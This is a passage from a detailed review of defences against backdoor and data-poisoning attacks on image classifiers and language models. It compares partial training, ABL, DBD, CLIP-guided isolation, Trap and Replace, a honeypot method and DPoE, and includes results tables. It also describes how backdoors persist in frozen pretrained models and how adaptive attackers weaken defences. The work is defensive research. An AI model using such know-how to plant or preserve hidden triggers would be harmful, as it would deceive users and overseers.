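Li and Gao tested partial training against four attacks on three data sets. BadNets was applied to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; Blend and SIG to CIFAR-10; and WaNet to TSRD, a set of 6,164 pictures of traffic signs in 58 categories. The rivals were ABL, neural attention distillation (NAD) and super-fine-tuning (SFT). NAD and SFT repair a backdoored network with the help of clean images, and Li and Gao gave them extra clean sets equal to 10 and 20 per cent of the poisoned data. ABL and partial training received none. Each cell gives the clean accuracy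 followed by the attack success rate, in per cent:

| Attack and data | No defence | ABL | NAD | SFT | Partial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, MNIST | 98.0 / 100 | 65.0 / 4.3 | 97.4 / 0.4 | 98.0 / 0 | 96.5 / 0.7 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 79.9 / 92.6 | 79.3 / 10.6 | 70.2 / 6.5 | 71.1 / 9.4 | 79.0 / 0.2 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 79.5 / 97.6 | 67.2 / 1.1 | 67.2 / 7.8 | 81.0 / 10.0 | 79.2 / 0.2 |
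| WaNet, TSRD | 72.0 / 97.1 | 66.7 / 10.3 | 36.1 / 4.7 | 69.5 / 3.6 | 73.2 / 0.1 |

Partial training brought the attack success rate below 1 per cent in all four tests, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. Its attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and TSRD were the lowest in the table. NAD and SFT did better on both measures on MNIST, but they had the advantage of the extra clean images.

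The comparison is less convincing because the rival methods did worse than one would expect. Against SIG on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered clean accuracy by 12 points here, but Li and colleagues found in their own test of the same attack that ABL raised it from 84 to 88 per cent. Li and colleagues used a different network and augmented the images with random crops and flips for part of the training, while Li and Gao used no augmentation. ABL's accuracy of 65 per cent on MNIST also suggests that something went wrong, since handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify. The network may have learned many clean digits as quickly as the patch, so that ABL isolated and unlearned them. Partial training would be vulnerable to the same problem.

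Each attack except Blend and SIG was tested on its own data set, so it is unclear from the table whether differences in the results come from the difficulty of the attack or of the data. The table has no result for BadNets on CIFAR-10, the most common test in this field.

The success rates on CIFAR-10 seem too low for a repaired network that simply ignores the trigger. After partial training, the network misclassifies about 21 per cent of clean test images. If its mistakes on images of other classes were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, it would call about 2.3 per cent of them birds even without the trigger. The reported rate with the trigger is 0.2 per cent, roughly a tenth of this. Either the trigger now makes the network less likely to answer "bird", or the network has become less likely to give that answer for any image. The last step could produce both effects by raising the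 loss on images labelled "bird".

If the network had become less likely to label any image a bird, its accuracy on clean birds would be lower. Overall accuracy would barely show this, because birds make up only a tenth of the test set. The 0.9-point drop against Blend could be a 9-point drop on birds and no drop on the other classes. Li and Gao don't report accuracy for each class or how often the network gives a patched ship its correct label again.

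On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 0.4 per cent for a network with 96.5 per cent accuracy. The differences between 0, 0.4 and 0.7 per cent in the first row are therefore too small to be much evidence of which defence is better.

### What a fixed isolation rate costs

Partial training always isolates a tenth of the data, whatever the poisoning rate. What this means for the CIFAR-10 tests depends on how many images were poisoned, which Li and Gao describe in two ways. They describe the clean-label version of the data set as having 2,500 poisoned images, or 5 per cent of the whole. But when describing the attacks, they report poisoning 10 per cent "of the samples" with Blend and 30 per cent with SIG, and call both attacks clean-label.

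The second pair of figures cannot refer to the whole training set, because 30 per cent of it is 15,000 images and a clean-label attack can use only the 5,000 bird images. If the figures are shares of the bird class, they equal 500 images for Blend and 1,500 for SIG, or 1 and 3 per cent of the training set.

Blend raises a further doubt because it is normally a dirty-label attack, and Li and colleagues list it as one. If Li and Gao poisoned only 500 correctly labelled birds, a success rate of 92.6 per cent would be surprisingly high, because Turner and colleagues' patch worked poorly on correctly labelled images. The rate is still possible, since an overlay that covers the whole picture may be easier to learn than a small patch. But it would be easier to explain if Li and Gao had changed the labels, in which case 10 per cent could mean 5,000 images from all classes.

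The isolated part contains 5,000 images in every case, which limits its precision:

| Reading of the poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Highest possible precision | Fewest clean images isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, 10% of the bird class | 500 | 10% | 4,500 |
| SIG, 30% of the bird class | 1,500 | 30% | 3,500 |
| Either attack, 5% of the training set | 2,500 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Blend as a dirty-label attack, 10% of the training set | 5,000 | 100% | 0 |

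These are best cases, in which the method finds every poisoned image. Under the first three interpretations, the last step raises the loss on thousands of clean images even if the ranking is perfect. The isolated part is also exactly as large as one class of CIFAR-10. In a clean-label attack, a second network that learns the target class easily could place nearly all the bird images in the isolated part, whether or not they are poisoned.

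Other isolation methods wrongly isolate far fewer clean images. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, report that their method found 99.95 per cent of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 on average and wrongly isolated 0.06 per cent of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, partial training must isolate at least 5.3 per cent of the clean images, nearly ninety times that share.

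Li and colleagues also tested ABL with isolation rates from 1 to 20 per cent. Higher rates lowered the attack success rate further but harmed clean accuracy, while rates below 5 per cent worked reasonably well against all six attacks they tried. They assumed that the isolation rate would be much smaller than the poisoning rate. In most of the CIFAR-10 results for partial training, the isolation rate is instead larger than the poisoning rate.

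The two learning rates may partly explain why clean accuracy hardly fell. With batches of equal size, an epoch contains nine times as many updates on the presumed-clean part as on the suspected part, and each uses ten times the learning rate. The presumed-clean part also contains thousands of images similar to the clean ones in the suspected part. If the network gets worse at recognizing a bird in the suspected part, training on the other birds will probably restore much of the lost accuracy. The presumed-clean part doesn't reinforce the trigger in the same way, provided that few poisoned images remain in it. This explanation is plausible for a dirty-label attack, but less so if most of the birds are in the suspected part.

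On MNIST, the method may have isolated too few images to catch all the poisoned ones. Li and Gao say in one place that they took 10 per cent of each class, and in another that they poisoned 20 per cent of the data. The higher figure would mean 12,000 poisoned images out of 60,000, and the method can isolate at most 6,000. At least 6,000 would stay in the presumed-clean part, and the last step would keep teaching the network the trigger from them at the higher learning rate. Yet the attack succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time. If the 20 per cent figure is right, the unlearning must have worked even though the split missed at least half of the poisoned images.

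For the traffic signs, Li and Gao augmented the 4,170 training images fivefold before training, to about 20,850. They poisoned 10 per cent of these, the same share that the method isolates. This is the only test where the stated rates are consistent and would allow a perfect split.

### Does freezing improve the separation?

None of these results measures isolation directly. Li and Gao planted the poison themselves, so they could have calculated the precision and recall of isolation, but they report neither. A low final attack success rate is weak evidence of good isolation, because unlearning can succeed with very few poisoned images. In one test, Li and colleagues poisoned half of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, and ABL isolated only 1 per cent of the images. Its recall therefore could not exceed 2 per cent, yet the attack success rate fell from 100 to 5 per cent.

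The central claim of partial training is that a network separates poisoned from clean samples better with frozen layers than without them, but Li and Gao don't compare the two. The comparison would have taken little extra computation, because the base network has already been trained on the same data and one more pass would give its loss on every image. A frozen network may well do better than the ordinary network used in the ABL experiments, where the lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images were mostly clean, but Li and Gao need to show this to justify training a second network.

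Li and Gao do not vary the number of frozen layers or the isolation rate. They report one figure for each test, without repeated runs, so the spread between runs is unknown. They describe partial training as needing very little computing power but give no timings. They do not test the method against an attacker who adapts to it, for instance by adding cover samples, or on unpoisoned data. Li and colleagues did test ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy from 89.1 to 88.4 per cent, though with an isolation rate of only 1 per cent.

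Li and Gao's May 2024 preprint does not link to code, and no one seems to have independently replicated its results. Later that year, they and three co-authors published what appears to be a revised version, *Partially training, isolating and unlearning, mitigating backdoor attack*, at the IEEE Big Data conference. The gaps described here are in the preprint.

A fairly small experiment could test the claim. A researcher would poison CIFAR-10 with a known set of images and train several versions of ResNet-50 on it: one with every layer trainable, one with early layers frozen at random weights, and one with early layers copied from the base network and new layers above them. The number of frozen layers would range from none to perhaps half the network. After each epoch, the researcher would rank all images by loss and compute precision and recall at several isolation rates. For clean-label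 attacks, the researcher would also need to rank the birds alone, because in a ranking of all images, a method that only isolates the easiest class can look successful. Several runs with different random starting points would show how stable the ranking is.

The researcher should compare the frozen and ordinary networks at the same average loss on clean images, as well as after the same number of epochs. Freezing may slow down learning of the clean task, so a frozen network after ten epochs could look like an ordinary network after five. If the frozen network still ranks the poisoned images lower at equal clean loss, freezing itself improves the separation. If the difference disappears, stopping the ordinary network earlier would achieve the same result without freezing any layers.

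A second control would keep the last step of the method but replace the suspected part with 5,000 images drawn at random. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, about 250 of these would be poisoned, and 2,250 poisoned images would remain outside the sample. The backdoor would probably survive, and comparing the result with that of the full method would indicate how much the isolation contributes. Repeating the last step with the 5,000 images on which the base network has the lowest loss would show how much of that contribution depends on the frozen layers.

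## What changes when the feature extractor is frozen and only the classifier is trained?

Partial training freezes a few early layers and leaves the rest of the network able to learn the trigger. Decoupling-based defence (DBD), by Huang and colleagues, freezes nearly the whole network. It first trains the feature extractor without labels, then freezes it and trains only the classifier on top. In ResNet-18, the network they used, this classifier is a single layer with about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. When only the classifier is trained, a poisoned image with a wrong label tends to have a high loss, whereas ABL and partial training look for poisoned images among those with the lowest losses.

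### The three stages of DBD

The extracted features can serve as coordinates, so that images with similar features lie close together. Huang and colleagues plotted the images of a poisoned CIFAR-10 in this way. In networks trained with labels, the poisoned images formed a cluster of their own. In networks trained without labels, they lay among the images of their true class. DBD makes use of this difference:

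1. Train the extractor on all images without their labels, a technique called self-supervised learning. DBD uses a procedure named SimCLR, which makes two altered versions of each image by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring. Training moves the two versions closer together in feature space and away from the other images.
2. Freeze the extractor and train the classifier for ten epochs on all images with their labels, using symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for data with wrong labels. Then rank the images by loss and treat the lower half as credible.
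3. Unfreeze the extractor and fine-tune the whole network. The credible images keep their labels. The others lose their labels but stay in the training set, and a procedure named MixMatch guesses new ones from the network's own predictions. DBD repeats the ranking after every epoch.

For an altered image i and its partner j, the loss in the first stage is

L = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

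where z stands for an image's features, sim measures how similar two sets of features are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other altered images in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. It contains no label, so this stage cannot connect the patch with "bird". Cropping and colour changes also damage many triggers.

### The same truck in both methods

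In the running example, 250 of the 5,000 truck pictures carry the patch and the label "bird". If DBD's frozen extractor ignores the patch completely and maps all 5,000 trucks to the same features, the classifier must give them all the same prediction. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when that prediction matches the mix of labels, which is 95 per cent "truck" and 5 per cent "bird". The loss is then −log 0.95, or about 0.05, for a clean truck and −log 0.05, or about 3.0, for a patched one.

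In partial training, the later layers can still learn to detect the patch and connect it with "bird". If the network gives the patched truck a 98 per cent probability of being a bird, its loss is 0.02. An ordinary truck might get only 40 per cent for its correct label, because the frozen layers have made the network worse at recognising trucks, and its loss would be 0.92. The table extends the example to birds. The DBD losses follow from the idealised extractor, and those for partial training are invented:

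| Image | Label | Loss in DBD | Loss in partial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | truck | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Patched truck | bird | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Clean bird | bird | about 0 | 0.92 |
| Patched bird | bird | about 0 | 0.02 |

A defender who looked for the patched truck at the wrong end of either ranking would keep it and discard clean images. The partial-training column shows what Li and Gao intend. They state that the partly frozen network separated the samples better than the fully trained one in most cases, but they give no figures.

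Poisoned images that already belong to the target class, like the patched bird, are a problem for DBD even in a dirty-label attack. An attacker who picks images evenly from ten classes will take a tenth of them from the target class, and those images will have correct labels. Zhao and Wressnegger observed that such images keep a low loss in DBD and restore the backdoor. If DBD isolated all the other poisoned images and few of these, its recall would be about 90 per cent. They measured a recall of 91 per cent for both BadNets and Blend with a small network, WideResNet-16-1.

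### What the frozen layers learned from

Freezing the extractor does not by itself block a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised extractor with one trained on the poisoned labels and left the rest of DBD unchanged, all four attacks they tried succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. With the self-supervised extractor, training only the classifier on all the data, including the poisoned samples, kept the success rate between 5 and 7 per cent. Clean accuracy was only about 82 per cent at that point, but DBD's final stage raised it to between 91 and 92 per cent and brought the attack success rate below 2 per cent.

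Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested the influence of the extractor more directly. They studied FLIP, an attack that changes 3 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images, yet makes a network respond to a trigger. For each image, they found the 20 nearest neighbours in feature space and counted how many had a different label. They kept this check the same and changed only the extractor. In an attack that turns dogs into cats, a randomly chosen poisoned image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one with the following probability:

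| Source of the features | Probability |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model, frozen | 0.967 |
| The same network trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

A random ranking would score 0.5. The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need the check. It shows that the problem comes from training on the poisoned labels rather than from training on labels in general.

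The frozen features were less reliable when the classes looked alike. A related check compares each image with the average of each class. It removed an attack that made the network classify trucks as deer, but about a quarter of the attack survived for three pairs of similar classes, such as dogs and cats. A dog that resembles a cat does not clearly contradict the label "cat". This check was also the first to fail when Dey and Islam let the attacker choose labels with the defence in mind.

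Layers that have learned from the poisoned labels could help partial training, which needs a network that responds to the trigger, but they defeat the purpose of DBD.

### Results and cost

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and on 30 classes of ImageNet. They poisoned 5 per cent of the data, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned a quarter of the target class. Each cell gives the clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate, in per cent:

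| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, DBD | ImageNet subset, no defence | ImageNet subset, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9 / 100 | 92.4 / 1.0 | 80.2 / 90.5 | 81.0 / 0.3 |
| Blend | 94.1 / 98.3 | 92.2 / 1.7 | 82.1 / 95.6 | 81.6 / 0.2 |
| WaNet | 94.3 / 98.6 | 91.2 / 0.4 | 81.0 / 96.2 | 82.1 / 0.3 |
| Label-consistent | 94.8 / 99.2 | 91.5 / 0.3 | not tested | not tested |

Replacing SimCLR with either of two other self-supervised methods gave similar results on CIFAR-10. DBD also withstood an attacker who knew the network's architecture and designed a trigger to make poisoned images cluster in a self-supervised extractor. Although this trigger could alter the whole image, the attack succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect the trigger was fitted too closely to the attacker's own extractor and lost its effect when the defender trained a new one.

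The main drawback is longer training. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 19.25 hours for DBD on CIFAR-10, 37 times the 0.52 hours for ordinary training. However, they trained the extractor for 1,000 epochs, while Huang and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments and found this sufficient. Huang and colleagues report that SimCLR takes about four times as long as ordinary training and the final stage about twice as long. If these multiples apply to each epoch, 100 epochs of SimCLR and 190 of fine-tuning take as long as 780 ordinary epochs, or about four times their standard run of 200.

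### Why correct labels hide the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger also measured how well DBD splits the data. For most attacks, they poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. DBD isolates 25,000 images, so its precision cannot exceed 20 per cent. For BadNets, the 91 per cent recall came with 18 per cent precision. DBD can tolerate this low precision because the isolated clean images lose only their labels and still contribute to the final training.

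Against the label-consistent attack (CLB) on CIFAR-10, DBD's recall was 50.5 per cent with both networks tested. Picking half of the images at random would have found 50 per cent of the poisoned ones. One would expect this result if the extractor does not respond to the trigger when every label is correct.

The precision of 10.1 per cent does not fit the attack Zhao and Wressnegger describe. They say they poisoned half of the target class, or 2,500 images, which would limit precision to 10 per cent. The reported figures match poisoning of the entire class of 5,000 images. Recall is at chance level in either case.

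Removing the labels of isolated images may not help much against clean-label poison. If the final stage relabels a patched bird image, the new label will probably be "bird" again, and the whole network, no longer frozen, can learn to associate the patch with that label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also concludes that checking labels against content suits dirty-label attacks but can miss clean-label poison.

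By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that only 13 of 1,250 images poisoned by the label-consistent attack remained in the credible half. They point out that the attack's slight distortion can make an image resemble other classes to a network, so that the correct label looks wrong.

The choice of target class may be another reason. In their experiment, 33 per cent of the 2,250 highest-loss images in the target class were poisoned, compared with 25 per cent of the whole class, so DBD only weakly separated poisoned from clean images within the class. The target class was "cat", which networks often confuse with "dog", so most cats, clean or poisoned, probably had a high loss and ended up in the isolated half. Zhao and Wressnegger used aeroplanes, which are easier to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested DBD against this attack with several target classes, which would show how much the choice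 matters.

ABL and DBD have nearly opposite weaknesses, as a comparison by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, shows. It includes three clean-label attacks and two that alter only labels. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence, in per cent:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | ABL | DBD |
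|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | images | 0.4 | 97.5 |
| Label-consistent | images | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| CTRL | images | 2.4 | 57.8 |
| FLIP | labels | 99.6 | 1.6 |
| GCB | labels | 100 | 6.9 |

SIG, the label-consistent attack and CTRL add a pattern to the training images that a network can learn quickly, but they keep the labels correct. FLIP and GCB change only the labels. Either method should detect attacks that both add a pattern and mislabel images, though later comparisons disagree about how well DBD handles some of them.

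### When the reversal fails

DBD can also rank most clean images as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, Zhao and Wressnegger found that DBD isolated only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the poisoned images in five dirty-label attacks, all of which then succeeded completely. A random half of the training images would contain about 50 per cent of the poisoned ones, so nearly all the poisoned images must have had a lower loss than most clean ones.

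Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning the clean task, which makes the losses of clean and poisoned samples overlap. But overlap alone would give a recall of around 50 per cent. The imbalance between labels may explain the difference. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, about 10,450 images have the target label, while every other class has about 450. A classifier with poor features can learn little beyond these frequencies, so it would give any image a probability of about 10 per cent for the target class and 0.45 per cent for each other class. The loss would then be 2.3 for a poisoned image and 5.4 for a typical clean one.

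If this is the reason, DBD needs an extractor good enough for an image's content to outweigh the frequency of its label, which is much easier with 10 classes than with 200. The extractor may also have encoded the triggers themselves, and the recall figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Using a pretrained model as the frozen part

A defender can avoid the long self-supervised stage by using a public pretrained model. Xu and colleagues use CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the names of the classes. Their method, CLIP-Guided Defense (CGD), ranks every training image twice, once by its loss under CLIP and once by its loss under an ordinary network trained on the suspect data for five epochs.

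CGD flags an image if it is in the highest tenth of the CLIP ranking or the lowest tenth of the other ranking. The patched truck labelled "bird" can appear in both, since CLIP classifies it as a truck while the ordinary network has learned to associate the patch with "bird". A patched bird has a low loss under CLIP but can still fall in the lowest tenth of the other ranking. Only the CLIP ranking should flag an image with a wrong label and no trigger.

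The suspected part contains between 10 and 20 per cent of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, at least half of it is clean. CGD uses a stricter rule for the presumed-clean part, excluding the highest fifth of the CLIP ranking and the lowest fifth of the other ranking. It leaves the images in between out of both parts.

After a further unlearning stage, none of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 0.7 per cent of the time, and the average clean accuracy was 93.2 per cent. These success rates measure the complete defence, so they don't show how accurate the split was. The whole defence took 1,154 seconds, of which 997 was training the ordinary network. DBD took 26,971 seconds in the same comparison.

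CLIP does not have to be very accurate for the defence to work. Xu and colleagues added noise to its outputs until it classified only 11.6 per cent of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the defence still kept the success rate of every tested attack to at most 5 per cent. The defence failed in one test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CLIP classified 13.4 per cent of these digits correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and a dirty-label attack called BPP succeeded every time. On the same data, the ordinary network's losses were enough to keep the success rates of two other attacks, Blend and CTRL, below 9 per cent.

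A public model could also contain a backdoor. In the worst case that Xu and colleagues tested, CLIP had been backdoored with the same trigger and target class as the poisoned data, so its prediction for the patched truck would match the poisoned label. With the BadNets trigger used in this test, CGD still reduced the attack success rate to 0.1 per cent, because the ordinary network had learned the patch early. A trigger that the ordinary network learns slowly would be harder to detect, because both rankings might miss it.

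### When the frozen part contains the backdoor

Developers often keep a pretrained language model fixed and train only a small number of parameters. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens if the pretrained model already has a backdoor. In one test, they trained the language model LLaMA further on clean film reviews. The success rate of a trigger sentence fell to 14 per cent when they trained all the parameters, but stayed at 100 per cent when they trained only a few.

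This complements the result of Zhu and colleagues, who limited the training of a clean pretrained model in a similar way and kept it from learning a trigger in new data. Training few parameters tends to preserve what the frozen part contains, whether a clean model or a backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues use the persistence of the backdoor to detect it. They train a few of the backdoored model's parameters on clean texts with randomly replaced labels. The random labels contain no useful information about the task, so the model's confidence on ordinary reviews drops towards 0.5 when there are two classes. But its confidence stays very high on texts that contain the trigger. The detector flags any input with confidence above 0.7.

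As in partial training, the defender makes a model worse at the ordinary task and expects it to keep responding to the trigger. But the detector examines texts that users submit to the finished model rather than splitting a training set. It also needs training texts without triggers. If some contained the trigger, the model would learn from their random labels that the trigger does not predict the target class, and the signal would weaken.

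With the language model RoBERTa, the detector reduced the success rate of attacks that insert a rare word from almost 100 per cent to zero, and that of attacks that insert a sentence from 99 to 0.2 per cent. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to detect. In one test with LLaMA, the detector reduced the success rate of such an attack only from 99 to 56 per cent.

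Freezing was not essential. In a test with BERT and a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 5.0 per cent with a detector that had few trained parameters and 3.6 per cent with one that had all its parameters trained on the random labels. Training few parameters saved memory and kept clean accuracy about 1.5 points higher, but the random labels were apparently the main reason the detectors could separate triggered from ordinary texts.

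## Can the trigger be confined to a small part of the network and removed with it?

Partial training and DBD weaken a network to rank the training samples. A defender can also train the whole network on the suspect data, confine the trigger to one small part of it, and then remove that part. This does not require a list of poisoned samples. Keeping the trigger out of the rest of the network is difficult because ordinary training tends to spread a backdoor over many layers. Four methods try to confine it.

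### A second task for the main body

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide an image classifier into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a light classification head. In WideResNet-16-1, the stem has 11 convolutional layers, and the head has two more plus the final classifying layer. For the first stage of training, they add another head that has to redraw the input image from the stem's output. Training on the poisoned data then minimises

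L = L_class + λ₁ · L_rec

where L_class is the cross-entropy loss, L_rec measures how far the redrawn image is from the original (plus a small penalty for roughness), and λ₁ is 10. In the second stage, the defender discards both heads, freezes the stem, and trains a new classification head from random parameters on a small set of clean images.

The extra head needs a patched ship's shape and colours to redraw it, so the stem has to pass these on even though the label is "bird". The classification head doesn't need them, because it can connect the patch with "bird". Wang and colleagues plotted the stem's output for cars with a trigger for "aeroplane". These cars lay among the aeroplanes without the redrawing task and among the other cars with it. The stem presumably passes on the trigger too, since it is part of the picture. But nothing in the clean images connects the trigger with the target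 class, so the new head does not learn the connection.

Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from about 98 to 4.8 per cent. The highest remaining rates were 12.7 per cent for a watermark trigger and 10.6 per cent for Blend. Average clean accuracy fell from 89 to 83 per cent. Most of this loss seems to come from training the new head on only 2,500 clean images. In two of the dirty-label attacks, replacing the head alone lowered accuracy by four to five points, while the redrawing task alone lowered it by at most one. With 250 clean images, the method still kept the success rate of an invisible trigger below 1 per cent, but accuracy dropped to 72 per cent.

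An ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows that the defence needs both. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | New head only | Redrawing task only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pattern | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Watermark | 51.9 | 99.8 | 12.0 |
| SIG | 27.0 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Label-consistent | 45.8 | 92.5 | 5.4 |

After the defender had replaced the last three layers, the triggers still worked in 27 to 100 per cent of cases (the "new head only" column). Ordinary training must therefore have put much of each backdoor in the first 11 layers.

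The result also depends on where the defender cuts the network. When the head was only the final layer, four attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time despite the redrawing task. A head of five layers kept their success rates between 0.4 and 14 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to between 74 and 77 per cent because there were too few clean images to train so many layers. In DBD, the defender can use only the final layer as the classifier because the extractor below it has learned without labels. In Trap and Replace, the labels still influence the stem during the first stage, and the stem layers closest to the head seem to learn the trigger from those labels.

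Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that plants the backdoor in hidden layers. In one setting, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time when they replaced only the head and 4.6 per cent when they used the full method. Other researchers had designed this attack to survive the reuse of a model for new tasks, so an attacker who optimised a trigger against the redrawing task might do better.

The method needs a clean set as well as the poisoned training data, so it cannot be used in the usual setting of isolation research. It also reduces accuracy when the data are not poisoned, from 89.8 to 83.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. ABL reached only 72.7 per cent in the same test, although Li and colleagues had reported a loss of less than one point. Wang and colleagues suspect that Li and colleagues used different settings for clean and poisoned data, which a defender could not do without knowing whether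 the data are poisoned.

### A honeypot on the lower layers of a language model

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that draws attacks away from the real system. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) attaches one to a pretrained language model while it trains on new data, without needing a set of clean samples.

They first tested what a classifier could learn from each layer of RoBERTa. They poisoned 5 per cent of the film reviews in SST-2, either with the meaningless word "bb" or by rewriting the text in a biblical style. They then froze the whole pretrained model and trained a small classifier, consisting of one transformer layer and an output layer, on the features from one layer at a time. With features from the lowest layers, this classifier soon had a very low loss on the poisoned reviews but a high loss on the clean ones. Earlier research found that the lower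 layers of such models mostly represent words and phrases, while the meaning of a sentence appears higher up. This could explain the difference, because a classifier can detect "bb" without knowing whether the review is favourable.

The honeypot is a classifier of the same kind, attached to the first layer. It trains with generalised cross-entropy,

L = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the sample's label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. A review with p = 0.81 therefore keeps 90 per cent of its usual influence on training, while a review with p = 0.09 keeps only 30 per cent. Samples that the honeypot already fits well, which are mostly poisoned, thus count for more.

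The honeypot trains alone for one epoch. After that, the main classifier also starts training, with a weight for each review that depends on

W(x) = (honeypot's loss on x) / (main classifier's recent average loss)

If W(x) is below 0.1, the main classifier does not train on the review. Suppose the main classifier's recent average loss is 0.60. If the honeypot has a loss of 0.02 on a review containing "bb", then W = 0.03 and the review has no effect. If the honeypot has a loss of 0.65 on a clean review, then W = 1.08 and the review counts fully. After training, the defender removes the honeypot.

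With RoBERTa on the film reviews, the honeypot reduced the success rates of the inserted-word and inserted-sentence attacks from 100 per cent to 7 and 8 per cent. Attacks using a biblical style and an altered sentence structure still succeeded in 21 and 23 per cent of cases. In the same comparison, the moderate-fitting defence of Zhu and colleagues left the success rates of the four attacks at 16, 52, 61 and 59 per cent. The honeypot lowered clean accuracy by at most two percentage points.

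The defence depends on its settings, however. When the honeypot trained alone for only 200 steps on SST-2, the inserted word still triggered the backdoor every time, whereas 400 steps reduced its success rate to 9 per cent. Lowering the threshold for W from 0.1 to 0.05 let through enough poisoned reviews to raise the success rate from 7 to 35 per cent. Raising it to 0.8 cut clean accuracy to 67 per cent, which a defender would notice, though they would not notice a backdoor that survived because the threshold was too low or the training too short.

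Tang and colleagues tested three ways for an attacker to make the network learn an inserted trigger sentence more slowly. After the defence, the attack still succeeded 8 per cent of the time with a lower poisoning rate, 10 per cent when training used only fragments of the trigger, and 18 per cent when half of the triggered texts kept their correct label, much like the cover samples of Guo and colleagues. With all three combined, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time. These methods weakened the honeypot somewhat but did not defeat it, probably because a trigger sentence is still easier to recognise from the lower layers than the sentiment of a review.

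The same researchers applied ABL to the whole of RoBERTa. Of the 1 per cent of texts that ABL isolated, at most 16 per cent were poisoned, and after unlearning, the attacks still worked in 67 to 91 per cent of cases. Like Zhu and colleagues, they attribute this to the pretrained model learning the task before the trigger. The honeypot learns the trigger first because it has no access to the upper layers, which contain most of what the pretrained model already knows that is useful for the task. The type of restriction placed on a pretrained model therefore matters, since limiting what training can change tends to hinder learning of the trigger, while cutting off the upper layers hinders learning of the task.

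### A product of two models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, also pair a language model with a shallow one made of its first few layers, but they combine the predictions instead of choosing which texts to ignore. If the main model gives the classes probabilities p and the shallow model gives them probabilities b, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + β · log b)

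This multiplies p by b^β for each class and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Training updates both models to lower the cross-entropy loss of p̂. Afterwards the defender keeps only the main model.

The main model learns little from a review whose label the shallow model already predicts with high confidence. Suppose there are two classes and β = 1. If the shallow model gives the label of a triggered review a probability of 0.98 and the main model gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.98, so the main model gets an update of strength 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. If both models give the label of a clean review a probability of 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5 and the update has strength 0.5, which is 25 times as large.

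The wrong labels still influence the model somewhat, and easy clean texts also lose influence. On a set of news articles with inserted trigger words, the product of experts alone lowered clean accuracy from 94.5 to 89.8 per cent. Adding a standard technique for noisy labels, which makes the model's predictions consistent when random parts of it are switched off, raised accuracy to 94.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues tried four such techniques, and none was best in every test. They call the complete method denoised product-of-experts (DPoE).

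Both language-model defences leave attack success rates that look high for some triggers. Liu and colleagues provide a useful reference by also testing a model trained only on clean data. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2 with the language model BERT, in per cent. The honeypot figures come from Tang and colleagues, who poisoned the data separately, so small differences mean little:

| Trigger | Model trained on clean data | Honeypot | DPoE |
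|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 11.2 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Inserted sentence | 21.9 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| Altered sentence structure | 25.2 | 29.0 | 23.0 |

Even a model without a backdoor assigned a quarter of the restructured reviews to the target class, because rewriting can obscure the reviewer's meaning and models make mistakes anyway. A remaining success rate of 20 to 30 per cent for this trigger therefore does not necessarily mean that the backdoor survived.

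DPoE also worked with the larger model Llama-2-7B, where attack success rates on SST-2 were between 7 and 20 per cent, including for an attack that mixed all three kinds of trigger.

### A shortcut beside an image network

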